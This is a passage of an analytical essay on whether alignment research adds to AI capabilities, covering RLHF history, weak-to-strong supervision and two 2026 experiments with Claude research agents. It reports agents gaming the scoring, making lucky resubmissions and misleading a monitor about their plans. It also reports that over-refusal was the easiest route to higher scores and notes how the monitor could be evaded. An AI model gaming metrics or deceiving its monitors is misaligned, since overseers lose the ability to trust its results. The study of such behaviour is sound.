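The comparisons in Ouyang and colleagues' paper partly bear this out. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples cut raters' preference for InstructGPT from 85% to 71%, so better prompting alone closed part of the gap. In one test, the researchers asked what a list in a piece of code was for. GPT-3 responded with multiple-choice options, although it answered the question in about half of repeated attempts. InstructGPT also followed instructions in areas that its new training data barely covered, such as code and languages other than English. Training can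 also bring out harmful abilities. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced output that was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

This is usually called elicitation, and it can only bring out what earlier training put into the model. It mostly changes what an ordinary user gets, since a skilled user could already have obtained some of it. But it weakens the rule about a fixed model and a small budget, because a little training may sharply raise the measured capability of a model with a lot of unused ability. A developer can check for this by comparing the new model with the old one, using the best prompts anyone can find.

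### Making products that sell

ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback and released in November 2022, had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Soon afterwards, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended his part in the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He conceded that the method made AI systems more useful and profitable, but said it did not seem to increase the kinds of capability that bear directly on risk. He thought it was unimportant to companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good responses worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it once it mattered commercially. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. In return, alignment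 researchers got a basic method that more ambitious proposals build on.

One commenter strongly disagreed. He argued that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that chat format and easy access mattered more, and that the public had not noticed how good the underlying models had become.

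Christiano and the critic had little evidence that isolated the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had released one model trained by imitation and a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano called the difference between them modest, but other commenters pointed out that the successor might also have been trained on different data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved badly in public and, by one outsider's guess, had not been trained with RLHF. Others attributed its behaviour to poor training in general.

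Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers than it first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, which would make $10 billion 2 to 5% of the total, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, AI that matches people in every area would arrive one to four weeks later, and the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These are all guesses, and the highest is about four months.

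Another commenter argued that if RLHF was bound to happen anyway, Christiano's work on it had no net effect, and if it wasn't, the work did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has effects even if it is inevitable, and that any harm must be weighed against the benefits. The reply is fair, but if others would soon have done the same work, the benefit of doing it first shrinks along with the harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same fact to support the opposite policy, arguing that since plenty of people will advance capabilities anyway, safety researchers can leave that to others and use the results later.

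A capability check on a fixed model won't detect this route. A company can more easily sell an assistant that never leaks its customers' secrets than one that occasionally does, even if both score the same on benchmarks, and it can spend the extra income on capabilities research. But this would happen even if no alignment score correlated with capability. Anyone who bases the absolute claim on commercial usefulness has therefore given up premises 2 and 3 and needs a different argument, about how much money better behaviour brings in and how the company spends it.

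### Better training signals

The 2017 experiments gave an early hint that research on an alignment score can also raise capability. On some tasks, systems that learned from human comparisons did better than systems that learned from the task's true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback may provide a "better-shaped" reward, one that guides learning more smoothly than the official score. A model can learn to do new things from a better signal, so its gains are not limited by what it already knows.

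Hendrycks and Mazeika expect alignment research to raise capability too wherever developers train on people's preferences about ordinary tasks, such as summaries, answers and code, because users prefer smarter models. Ren and colleagues similarly complain that many scalable oversight methods amount to ways of getting better results on mathematics and question answering, and that researchers increasingly use the term for feedback on a model's individual reasoning steps.

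The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* argues that alignment work will be a major contributor to building automated researchers. Research is hard to evaluate, and an AI system trained to score well on a flawed evaluation may learn to exploit the flaws. A method that prevented this would give developers a usable reward for fuzzy tasks in both alignment and capabilities research. The plan to automate alignment research needs such a method, but it might also do more for capabilities research than RLHF did. To avoid speeding up capabilities, the post suggests working on alignment benchmarks for future systems instead of methods for current ones, though it concedes that good benchmarks might speed up current methods too.

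Holding the model fixed and limiting the budget would not reveal this kind of externality. Such research produces training methods, and a method's effect on capability may appear only when a developer uses it at scale on tasks where existing rewards are poor. The risk is greatest in research on supervising stronger models, where the usual measure of success, performance gap recovered, is calculated from task accuracy.

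## An experiment scored by task accuracy: weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find better ways of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weak one. The agents did the research by themselves, with PGR as their only score. Their best score was far higher than the one two of the researchers had reached. Since PGR is a rescaled measure of accuracy, the result could count as progress in alignment, in capabilities, or in both.

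### A weak model in place of people

The problem dates from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. The paper starts from the fact that training on human feedback works when people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people will be weak supervisors of a strong model, because they won't be able to judge reliably whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run.

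Burns and colleagues had no such model to study, so they moved the problem down a level. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a larger model takes the place of the superhuman one. For any task with known answers, the experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train the large model, called the student, on those labels.
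3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The student might learn to copy its supervisor, including its mistakes. But a large model has already learned a lot from its original training. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some idea of whether the code follows the instructions. The supervisor then only has to show the student which task to do, not how to do it.

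In early experiments, when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between them. Training that also encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The methods worked much less well for predicting which chat responses people prefer.

### What the score measures

The formula for performance gap recovered is

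PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 79.4% has closed 19.4 points of the 20-point gap, which gives a PGR of 0.97. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

A more capable student doesn't automatically get a higher PGR, because it also raises the ceiling. If the ceiling in the example were 90%, the student would need 89.1% accuracy to keep its PGR of 0.97. With image classifiers, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. PGR rates a training method on a given pair of models, so unlike the scores in premise 2, it doesn't necessarily rise with the capability of the model. For a fixed pair, though, only the student's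 accuracy can change, so every gain in PGR is a gain in accuracy at some task.

Calculating PGR also requires the correct answers, which researchers have because they choose tasks that people can already check. Nobody would have them in the future situation the experiment represents.

Human mistakes may also be easier for the student to predict than a small model's mistakes, because the student was trained on vast amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues tested the effect of predictable mistakes by adding the weak model's answer to the text of every question, which made its mistakes trivially easy to copy. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to about 0.05 with the method that encourages confidence. When the researchers instead made the labels wrong at random, the student could learn to ignore the errors. PGR therefore depends heavily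 on whether the student can predict its supervisor's mistakes.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen and colleagues used two small open models from Alibaba, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters) as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion) as the student. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

The three datasets all consist of questions with two possible answers. In the chat dataset, the model picks the better of two responses. In the mathematics and coding datasets, it judges whether a solution or a program is correct. Each dataset has an ordinary test set and another drawn from different or harder material, such as competition problems for mathematics. The agents did their main work on the chat dataset, and the researchers reserved the other two to check whether the resulting methods worked elsewhere.

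The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The researchers removed the correct answers from the workspaces. To test an idea, an agent trained the student, sent the student's predictions to a remote server and got back a PGR. It could do this any number of times.

Each agent also received a deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight than others. Anthropic reports that without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was a little under three times the human score. The agents did worse when they were given a fixed sequence of steps. When they could organise their own work, they tested an idea using little compute before starting a full training run.

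### The scores on the chat dataset

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR on the chat dataset was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The research group EleutherAI had also found the problem hard. It used the same supervisor, with Llama 3 8B as the student. The students outperformed their supervisor across 21 datasets, but most of the group's attempts to improve on the basic training failed.

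The comparison with the two researchers was still uneven. They tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. *Takes on automating alignment*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. The post gives no evidence for this, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. The experiment shows that the agents were fast, but not necessarily that their ideas were better than a person's would have been. Speed is enough for premise 1, and one person would need 20 weeks of full-time work to match the agents' 800 hours.

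The score of 0.97 may also be too high because the agents could submit so many attempts. If the test set in the example above has 1,000 questions, the standard error of the student's accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points, or 0.064 on the PGR scale. If an agent submitted 100 equally good methods with independent errors, the best would appear about 0.16 better than it really was. The effect would be smaller in practice, because actual submissions share the same test questions and so their errors are not independent. Luck of this size could explain the last few steps of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but not the whole rise.

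Some agents also raised their scores without getting better at weak-to-strong supervision, by exploiting patterns in the datasets or flaws in the scoring. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. A limit on submissions would have helped only if it were extremely strict, at around 10 for hundreds of hours of work. The harder test sets didn't solve the problem either, because they contained some of the same patterns. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

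*Takes on automating alignment* otherwise favours this approach. It acknowledges that a badly designed task encourages cheating, but recommends that researchers turn more alignment problems into scores for agents to raise. Later experience at another organisation, Arcadia Impact, is less encouraging. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three of its projects with groups of Claude agents, and warns that a score often fails to capture what the researcher wanted. In the most successful project, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately and then devised harder measures of their own. Three projects are too few to settle the matter, but a repeat of the most successful one went much the same way.

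### How one of the methods works

Most of the agents' methods were simple enough for the researchers to follow. One method trains the student first on the half of the examples the supervisor is most confident about, then on all the examples at a lower learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68.

A method called EM Posterior reached 0.78. It corrects the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them, by combining them with what the student already believes:

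1. Ask the untrained student which of two chat responses is better, using several wordings and both orders. This gives a starting probability for each response, and shows how stable the student's opinion is.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each type of example. The estimate uses the supervisor's confidence, the stability of the student's opinion, and whether the two agree. It doesn't use any correct answers.
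3. Combine the student's starting probability with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule, and use the result as a new label.
4. Train the student on the new labels. Then use its improved predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again, correct the labels again, and retrain.

Suppose the student initially gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. Suppose also that on examples of this type, the supervisor picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The corrected probability that A is better is

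(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The method therefore changes the supervisor's label from B to A, though without much confidence. If the supervisor were more reliable, picking B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, the probability for A would fall to about 0.21, and the student would learn from the label B.

This makes more use of the student's existing knowledge, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. If the student had no opinion and began at 50%, the correction would never change the label from a supervisor that was better than chance.

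### Other tasks and a larger model

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding. They let themselves adjust each method's settings but not add or remove parts. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

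The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using the company's own training system and data on which chat responses are more helpful. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The underlying model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, much like those of the student that starts at 50% in the example. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out what the model knew, because they had it choose between A and B without reasoning first.

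The sources disagree about which method this trial tested. Anthropic's announcement says it was the agents' most effective one, and *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, also reports that the best method failed on the commercial model. But the technical report names EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. Since Anthropic says it tried only one idea, it probably hadn't tried the method with a PGR of 0.97 on a commercial model. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the agents' best work can't be used at scale, but there is no evidence yet that it can.

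### Alignment research, capabilities research, or both

This work could be called capabilities research because the agents were rewarded for making a model more accurate at judging chat responses, and the same methods could make a model more accurate at any task where the available labels are poor. Burns and colleagues list as an advantage of their set-up that researchers can apply it to "any task of interest".

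Predicting chat preferences has an especially direct commercial use, because a model that does it well can serve as the reward model in training on human feedback. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward model as one of their three test cases. If the trial on Sonnet 4 had succeeded, Anthropic would have had a better training signal for its products, which is one way alignment research can add to capability.

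Such methods can add only a limited amount of capability. When a program can supply the correct answers, a developer can train on them directly and reach the ceiling without a weak supervisor, so the PGR of 0.94 on mathematics is useful mainly as a sign that the method might work elsewhere. A student will also rarely do much better than its ceiling, though another model trained with that student as its reward model could still learn new skills.

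PGR doesn't measure general capability, and a student that gets better at choosing between two chat responses may not have improved at anything else. According to premise 3, research raises alignment scores mostly by raising capability. The experiment supports this only if capability includes accuracy on the task being trained. To test the premise in its original sense, the researchers would have had to compare the students' results on unrelated benchmarks before and after training.

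Alignment also needs ways to supervise stronger models. Burns and colleagues list four judgements they would like to elicit from a superhuman model: whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether the model is following the user's instructions, and whether code is safe to run. If a method elicited these judgements reliably, developers could train on them where human supervision fails.

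The procedure is the same in alignment and capabilities research, apart from the labels. The method helps with alignment if the labels are about whether code contains a hidden security flaw, and with capabilities if they are about which of two research ideas will produce a more capable model. A single result can be both an alignment result and a capabilities result, and calling it one or the other doesn't show which field will benefit more.

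A fully general solution might benefit alignment more than capabilities. Capabilities researchers with poor labels can often pay experts for better ones, but alignment researchers can't buy expert labels for the behaviour of a system that no expert understands.

On the other hand, capabilities research could benefit sooner. Human ratings already contain errors, and a developer could apply a better method of learning from such ratings in its next training run. The main benefit to alignment would come once models were far more capable than their supervisors, and today's experiments provide the weakest evidence about that situation. Burns and colleagues regard usefulness today as a sign that the research is on the right track, but they also say that alignment research often goes wrong by prioritizing present usefulness over resemblance to the eventual problem.

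Anthropic has a further reason for working on weak-to-strong supervision, the subject of the 2026 experiment. It hopes that a method that works across many subjects could train automated researchers to do fuzzy tasks, such as deciding the scope of a research project. Progress on a checkable score would then help with unscored work, contrary to premise 4. But the same training would make agents better at scoping capabilities projects. It would also be hard to tell whether the training had worked. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task.

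So far, no one has shown a practical gain from the agents' methods in either field. The methods work on two small models and, to varying degrees, on three datasets. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result doesn't mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

The lessons about running the agents may be easier to reuse. Giving each agent a different vague direction, letting it plan its own work, and having the agents share findings could help with any research problem that has a score. Anthropic has published the code, so a capabilities team could use the same setup. Wen and colleagues also suggest training future automated researchers on the logs of successful and failed experiments, which might make those systems better at machine learning research in general. This benefit to capabilities doesn't depend on PGR being related to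 capability, and automating any other well-scored alignment problem would produce similar lessons and logs. The benefit is probably small, because AI companies were already automating their own capabilities research.

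## An experiment scored by alignment benchmarks: ten alignment failures

In August 2026, four months after the weak-to-strong experiment, Chen and colleagues published a study in which Claude agents trained small models to misbehave less. Public benchmarks measured deception, sycophancy and eight other alignment failures. The agents improved the models' scores on all ten, apparently without making the models much more capable. This makes the study the strongest counterexample so far to the argument from capability.

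### How the agents searched for methods

Five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Four other Claude agents had already surveyed the literature for them. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

1. It read the survey and the results so far, searched the web and chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method, before it had any results.
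3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and approved or rejected it.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

The monitor rejected any method that used benchmark questions or trained on data written by the agent or a stronger model, so an agent couldn't just train a small model to imitate Claude. The agent was told which benchmarks it had to improve on, but was never shown their test questions.

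Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the result is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closes:

*c* = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.577, so a trained model would need about 0.746 to close 40% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over the *k* benchmarks:

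(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

This formula penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 81% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would score 19%, although the ordinary average is 54%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero.

A capability gate also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions that a program can verify.

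The best methods that passed the gate closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, as Chen and colleagues report:

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
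| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
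| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

### Training without new knowledge

The best method for reducing deception can raise a model's score without changing what the model knows. Gemma-2-2B names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but may change its answer if the user offers a tip for one they prefer. The agent's method collects the model's answers to neutral questions, then adds pressure to those questions and trains the model to give the same answers.

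Such training could teach the model to contradict everything it reads. To prevent this, the method includes pairs of passages that differ only in whether one statement is true or false. The model learns to correct the false statement and to continue from the true one. Other examples teach it to keep following harmless formatting instructions. The model itself wrote almost all the text it learns to produce, apart from a short fixed phrase that introduces a correction. The best human proposal for addressing deception used the same central idea.

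For sycophancy, the winning method shifts the model's internal activity in a direction that makes it less sycophantic, then trains the unmodified model to match the result. Chen and colleagues also ran more restricted searches. Agents that could use only ordinary training on example answers closed at most 6% of the gap, however they chose the examples. Agents that could also train the model to match its own output probabilities closed up to 18.7%, and agents that could use any technique closed up to 26.4%. These are single runs on one small model, but they suggest that the gains came mainly from the training method and not from additional data.

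Across all ten failures, 74% of the methods used the trained model's own outputs. This kind of training can bring out or suppress what a model already has, but it is unlikely to add new knowledge.

### Tests on new benchmarks, larger models and live conversations

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these hidden tests were closer to the originals than others. The power seeking test used new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on, while the prompt injection test switched from plain text to an agent using tools.

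The improvements persisted when the researchers then applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. They also used Petri, an automated tool that converses with a model to elicit misbehaviour. Another model grades the tested model's worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so Petri is the least biased by that selection of the three tests.

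The Petri results also show how much benchmark gains can overstate an improvement. For deception, the method that closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks lowered the Petri score in three-turn conversations from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well on Petri. The two measures agreed much better for prompt injection, where the Petri score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way, compared with 79% on the benchmarks.

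Using several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. A team with only one prompt injection benchmark to improve closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no progress, on average, on the tests they hadn't seen.

### Agents and human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

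The researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them after seeing the scores, while each team of agents tried roughly 150 methods. The geometric mean made this a serious disadvantage, because an otherwise good idea scores zero if one benchmark doesn't improve. On reward hacking and social bias, all the human ideas scored zero. Taking the best of 150 noisy results also inflates the agents' scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't regard this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

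According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the human figure averages all the proposals. The best human proposal closed 68%, so the difference between the best methods was much smaller.

The study still supports premise 1, that AI researchers speed up work with a checkable score. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results, though all the agents could read a survey of human research.

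The monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or misled the reviewer about their plans. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor depends on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that future agents may hide their intentions better.

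### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model trained much weaker ones, but the handover plan requires a weaker model to train a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (158, compared with 156 for Sonnet 5).

The Opus version had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together, as measured by Petri. It could create training data but not new training techniques. The rules also excluded methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or suspect more often that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65%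 of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

Anthropic describes the method as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The comparison is uneven because production training must also address problems outside the ten failures, and because Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the Petri score used in the comparison. The trial therefore shows that a slightly weaker model can reduce known problems in a stronger one, but not that it can replace the full procedure.

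High capability was not enough by itself to prevent the ten failures in this trial. The early version was already highly capable but still had them, and the released version closed 72% of the remaining gap. A broad conduct score may well follow capability across models, as Petrova and Burden found with a similar kind of test, but here a small amount of alignment training improved such a score substantially.

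### What happened to capability

MMLU scores stayed flat or rose in eight of the ten main experiments. GSM8K scores stayed flat or rose in seven and fell in the other three, including drops of 10 points for reward hacking and 5 points for social bias. IFEval scores fell in all ten experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The methods still passed because the gate is not very sensitive. It rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of the three tests lies entirely below the untrained model's. With accuracy *p* on *n* questions, each interval extends about 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) in either direction, so the score must fall by roughly twice that before the intervals separate. At 65% accuracy, this is 11 points for the 300 MMLU questions and 13 points for the 200 questions in each of the other tests. Chen and colleagues likewise say that the gate misses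 drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

Testing the difference between the two scores directly would reduce these limits to about 8 and 9 points, which would probably have been enough to detect the five large drops on IFEval. Comparing the two models' answers question by question could reduce them further. With the existing rule, detecting a 3-point drop would take nearly 3,900 questions per test. Running that many questions for every method an agent tries is impractical, but the researchers could have run a larger test on the ten winners.

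Although each drop on IFEval is within the margin of error, chance is unlikely to explain all ten. If the runs were independent and each score were as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The runs aren't fully independent, because several started from the same model and all used the same 200 prompts, but the consistency still suggests a real loss. Because IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions, the loss is in alignment as well as capability.

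Premise 3 predicts a gain in capability, which the gate doesn't rule out because it rejects only losses. A method that raised honesty by making the model much better at mathematics would have passed. The evidence against premise 3 therefore comes from the measured scores and from how the methods work. MMLU results that are "flat or higher" could include gains of a few points, which 300 questions can't distinguish from noise. But such gains could hardly explain most of the progress on deception, where larger models do worse, and they wouldn't fit with the fall in IFEval.

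The agents mostly had to guard against losing capability, and 63% of their methods included something to preserve it, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model or some ordinary training examples. This risk of losing capability resembles the "alignment tax" on GPT-3 more than a capability externality.

Refusing more requests was the easiest way to raise some of the scores. In a separate experiment, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour together in GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.61. Another scored 48.02 but was rejected because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed for this reason. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the four highest-scoring methods made the model refuse too much and also failed the check on school mathematics. An AI researcher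 looking for the easiest way to raise these scores would therefore tend to make the model less useful, whereas under premise 3 it would make the model more capable.

### Which of the ten scores follow capability

The choice of benchmarks limits how much the study can show about premises 2 and 3. If the scores had little connection with capability to begin with, it is less surprising that agents could raise them separately. Existing evidence varies widely between the ten suites:

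| Alignment failure | Evidence about the scores' correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Deception | Negative with training compute for honesty on MASK, the source of all the scored tests |
| Power seeking | Negative for MACHIAVELLI in older models; unmeasured for the other benchmark |
| Sycophancy | Negative in older models; possibly positive in newer ones |
| Jailbreaks | Weak and inconsistent in sign on related tests |
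| Concealing uncertainty | Low for a related measure of calibration; unmeasured for declining to answer |
| Social bias | Low on some other bias tests and high on others; unmeasured for this suite |
| Reward hacking | Unmeasured |
| Prompt injection | Unmeasured |
| Privacy violation | Unmeasured, though some questions test legal knowledge |
| Hallucination | Unmeasured, but probably positive |

No suite has a measured correlation with capability as high as those of TruthfulQA or ETHICS. The hallucination suite is the most likely to come close, because checking a claim against a document requires careful reading, which followed capability closely in the study by Ren and colleagues. The agents closed 40% of the gap on it, about as much as on power seeking. This hints that a score can depend on capability and still respond to other kinds of training, but nobody has measured how strongly the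 hallucination suite follows capability.

Results from one test don't necessarily apply to another with the same label. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy on the social bias test BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The social bias suite in the agents' experiment examines things like how a model writes reference letters, so BBQ results are weak evidence about that suite.

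The case for generalising is stronger for jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with disguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT, which supplied the hidden jailbreak test in Chen and colleagues' study. Across 19 models, scores on the two had a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. This suggests that the tests share something that knowledge can't explain, but it doesn't establish a general safety trait, because both measure compliance with harmful requests.

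The rules for choosing models also favoured a separation between alignment and capability. Chen and colleagues excluded any combination of model and failure in which a benchmark's starting score was below 0.05, because the model might lack a necessary ability. The rule makes sense for a study of alignment, but it removes cases where greater capability would fix the failure. It removes only the extreme ones, though, so a model that starts at 0.3 because it often misunderstands the questions would still qualify.

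### How far the study refutes the premises

Premise 2 concerns differences between models, but the study compares each model with a trained version of itself, so it can't overturn the high correlations that Ren and colleagues found. The study does show that a developer can put together checkable scores for several serious alignment failures without relying on the tests that follow capability most closely. This makes Premise 2 look much weaker as a description of the targets an automated alignment programme must use.

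The evidence against premise 3 is stronger. The agents made substantial progress on all ten failures with half an hour of training and no stronger teacher, using methods that mostly don't depend on new knowledge. They should have struggled under those limits if the usual way to improve these scores were to improve general capability. With a larger budget and permission to copy a stronger model, however, agents might well choose methods that improve alignment and capability together. The ban on stronger teachers is still realistic for a company's most capable model, since the company has no better one to copy.

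Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only known failures with existing tests, and that benchmarks and Petri are imperfect measures of behaviour in actual use. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Such training could undo them, for example by rewarding an agent for finishing its work by any means that works. These limitations make it less certain how much lasting alignment the agents produced, but they aren't evidence that the scores rose because of capability.

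The study therefore mainly weakens the argument's absolute claim, that work on alignment scores adds capability. The relative claim can still hold even if every method in the study works as reported, and Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

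## What happens to the alignment work that cannot be scored

Economists have studied the problem behind premises 1 and 4. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of the results. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a large bonus for high scores may lead the teacher to neglect what the tests leave out.

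A simplified version has one measured task and one unmeasured task. The worker puts effort *t*₁ into the measured task and *t*₂ into the unmeasured one, earns a bonus of α for each unit of *t*₁, and bears a cost of

½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + γ*t*₁*t*₂ − *mt*₂

Here *m* is how much the worker cares about the unmeasured task without any bonus, and γ is how much effort on one task adds to the difficulty of the other. The worker does best by choosing *t*₂ = *m* − γ*t*₁, so if γ is positive, each extra unit of measured work reduces unmeasured work by γ units. If a unit of measured work is worth *B*₁ to the employer and a unit of unmeasured work is worth *B*₂, the best bonus is *B*₁ − γ*B*₂. This leaves out the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, which lowers the best bonus. If both kinds of work are worth 1 and γ is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4. If γ is −0.3, because practice at one task helps with the other,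 the best bonus is 1.3, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself.

An agent told only to raise a score is in much the same position as the teacher. Some agents in the weak-to-strong experiment exploited flaws in the scoring instead of getting better at supervision. Research managers can be in this position too, since a project with numerical measures of progress is easier to defend when compute and staff are short.

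The comparison fails on effort because a teacher's hours are limited, while a developer can run another copy of an agent. Agents doing scored work take only compute and their supervisors' time away from unscored work. Strong rewards for scored alignment research therefore needn't reduce the unscored part. It may continue at its old speed, which is all Premise 4 requires.

The remedy also differs. An employer can lower the bonus and rely on *m*, because a good teacher already knows how to encourage curiosity. With an AI system, the reward in training helps create the skill, so removing the reward doesn't produce good judgement. A model does learn something about judging research from human writing, and it will attempt an unscored task if asked, but it's unclear how good the result will be.

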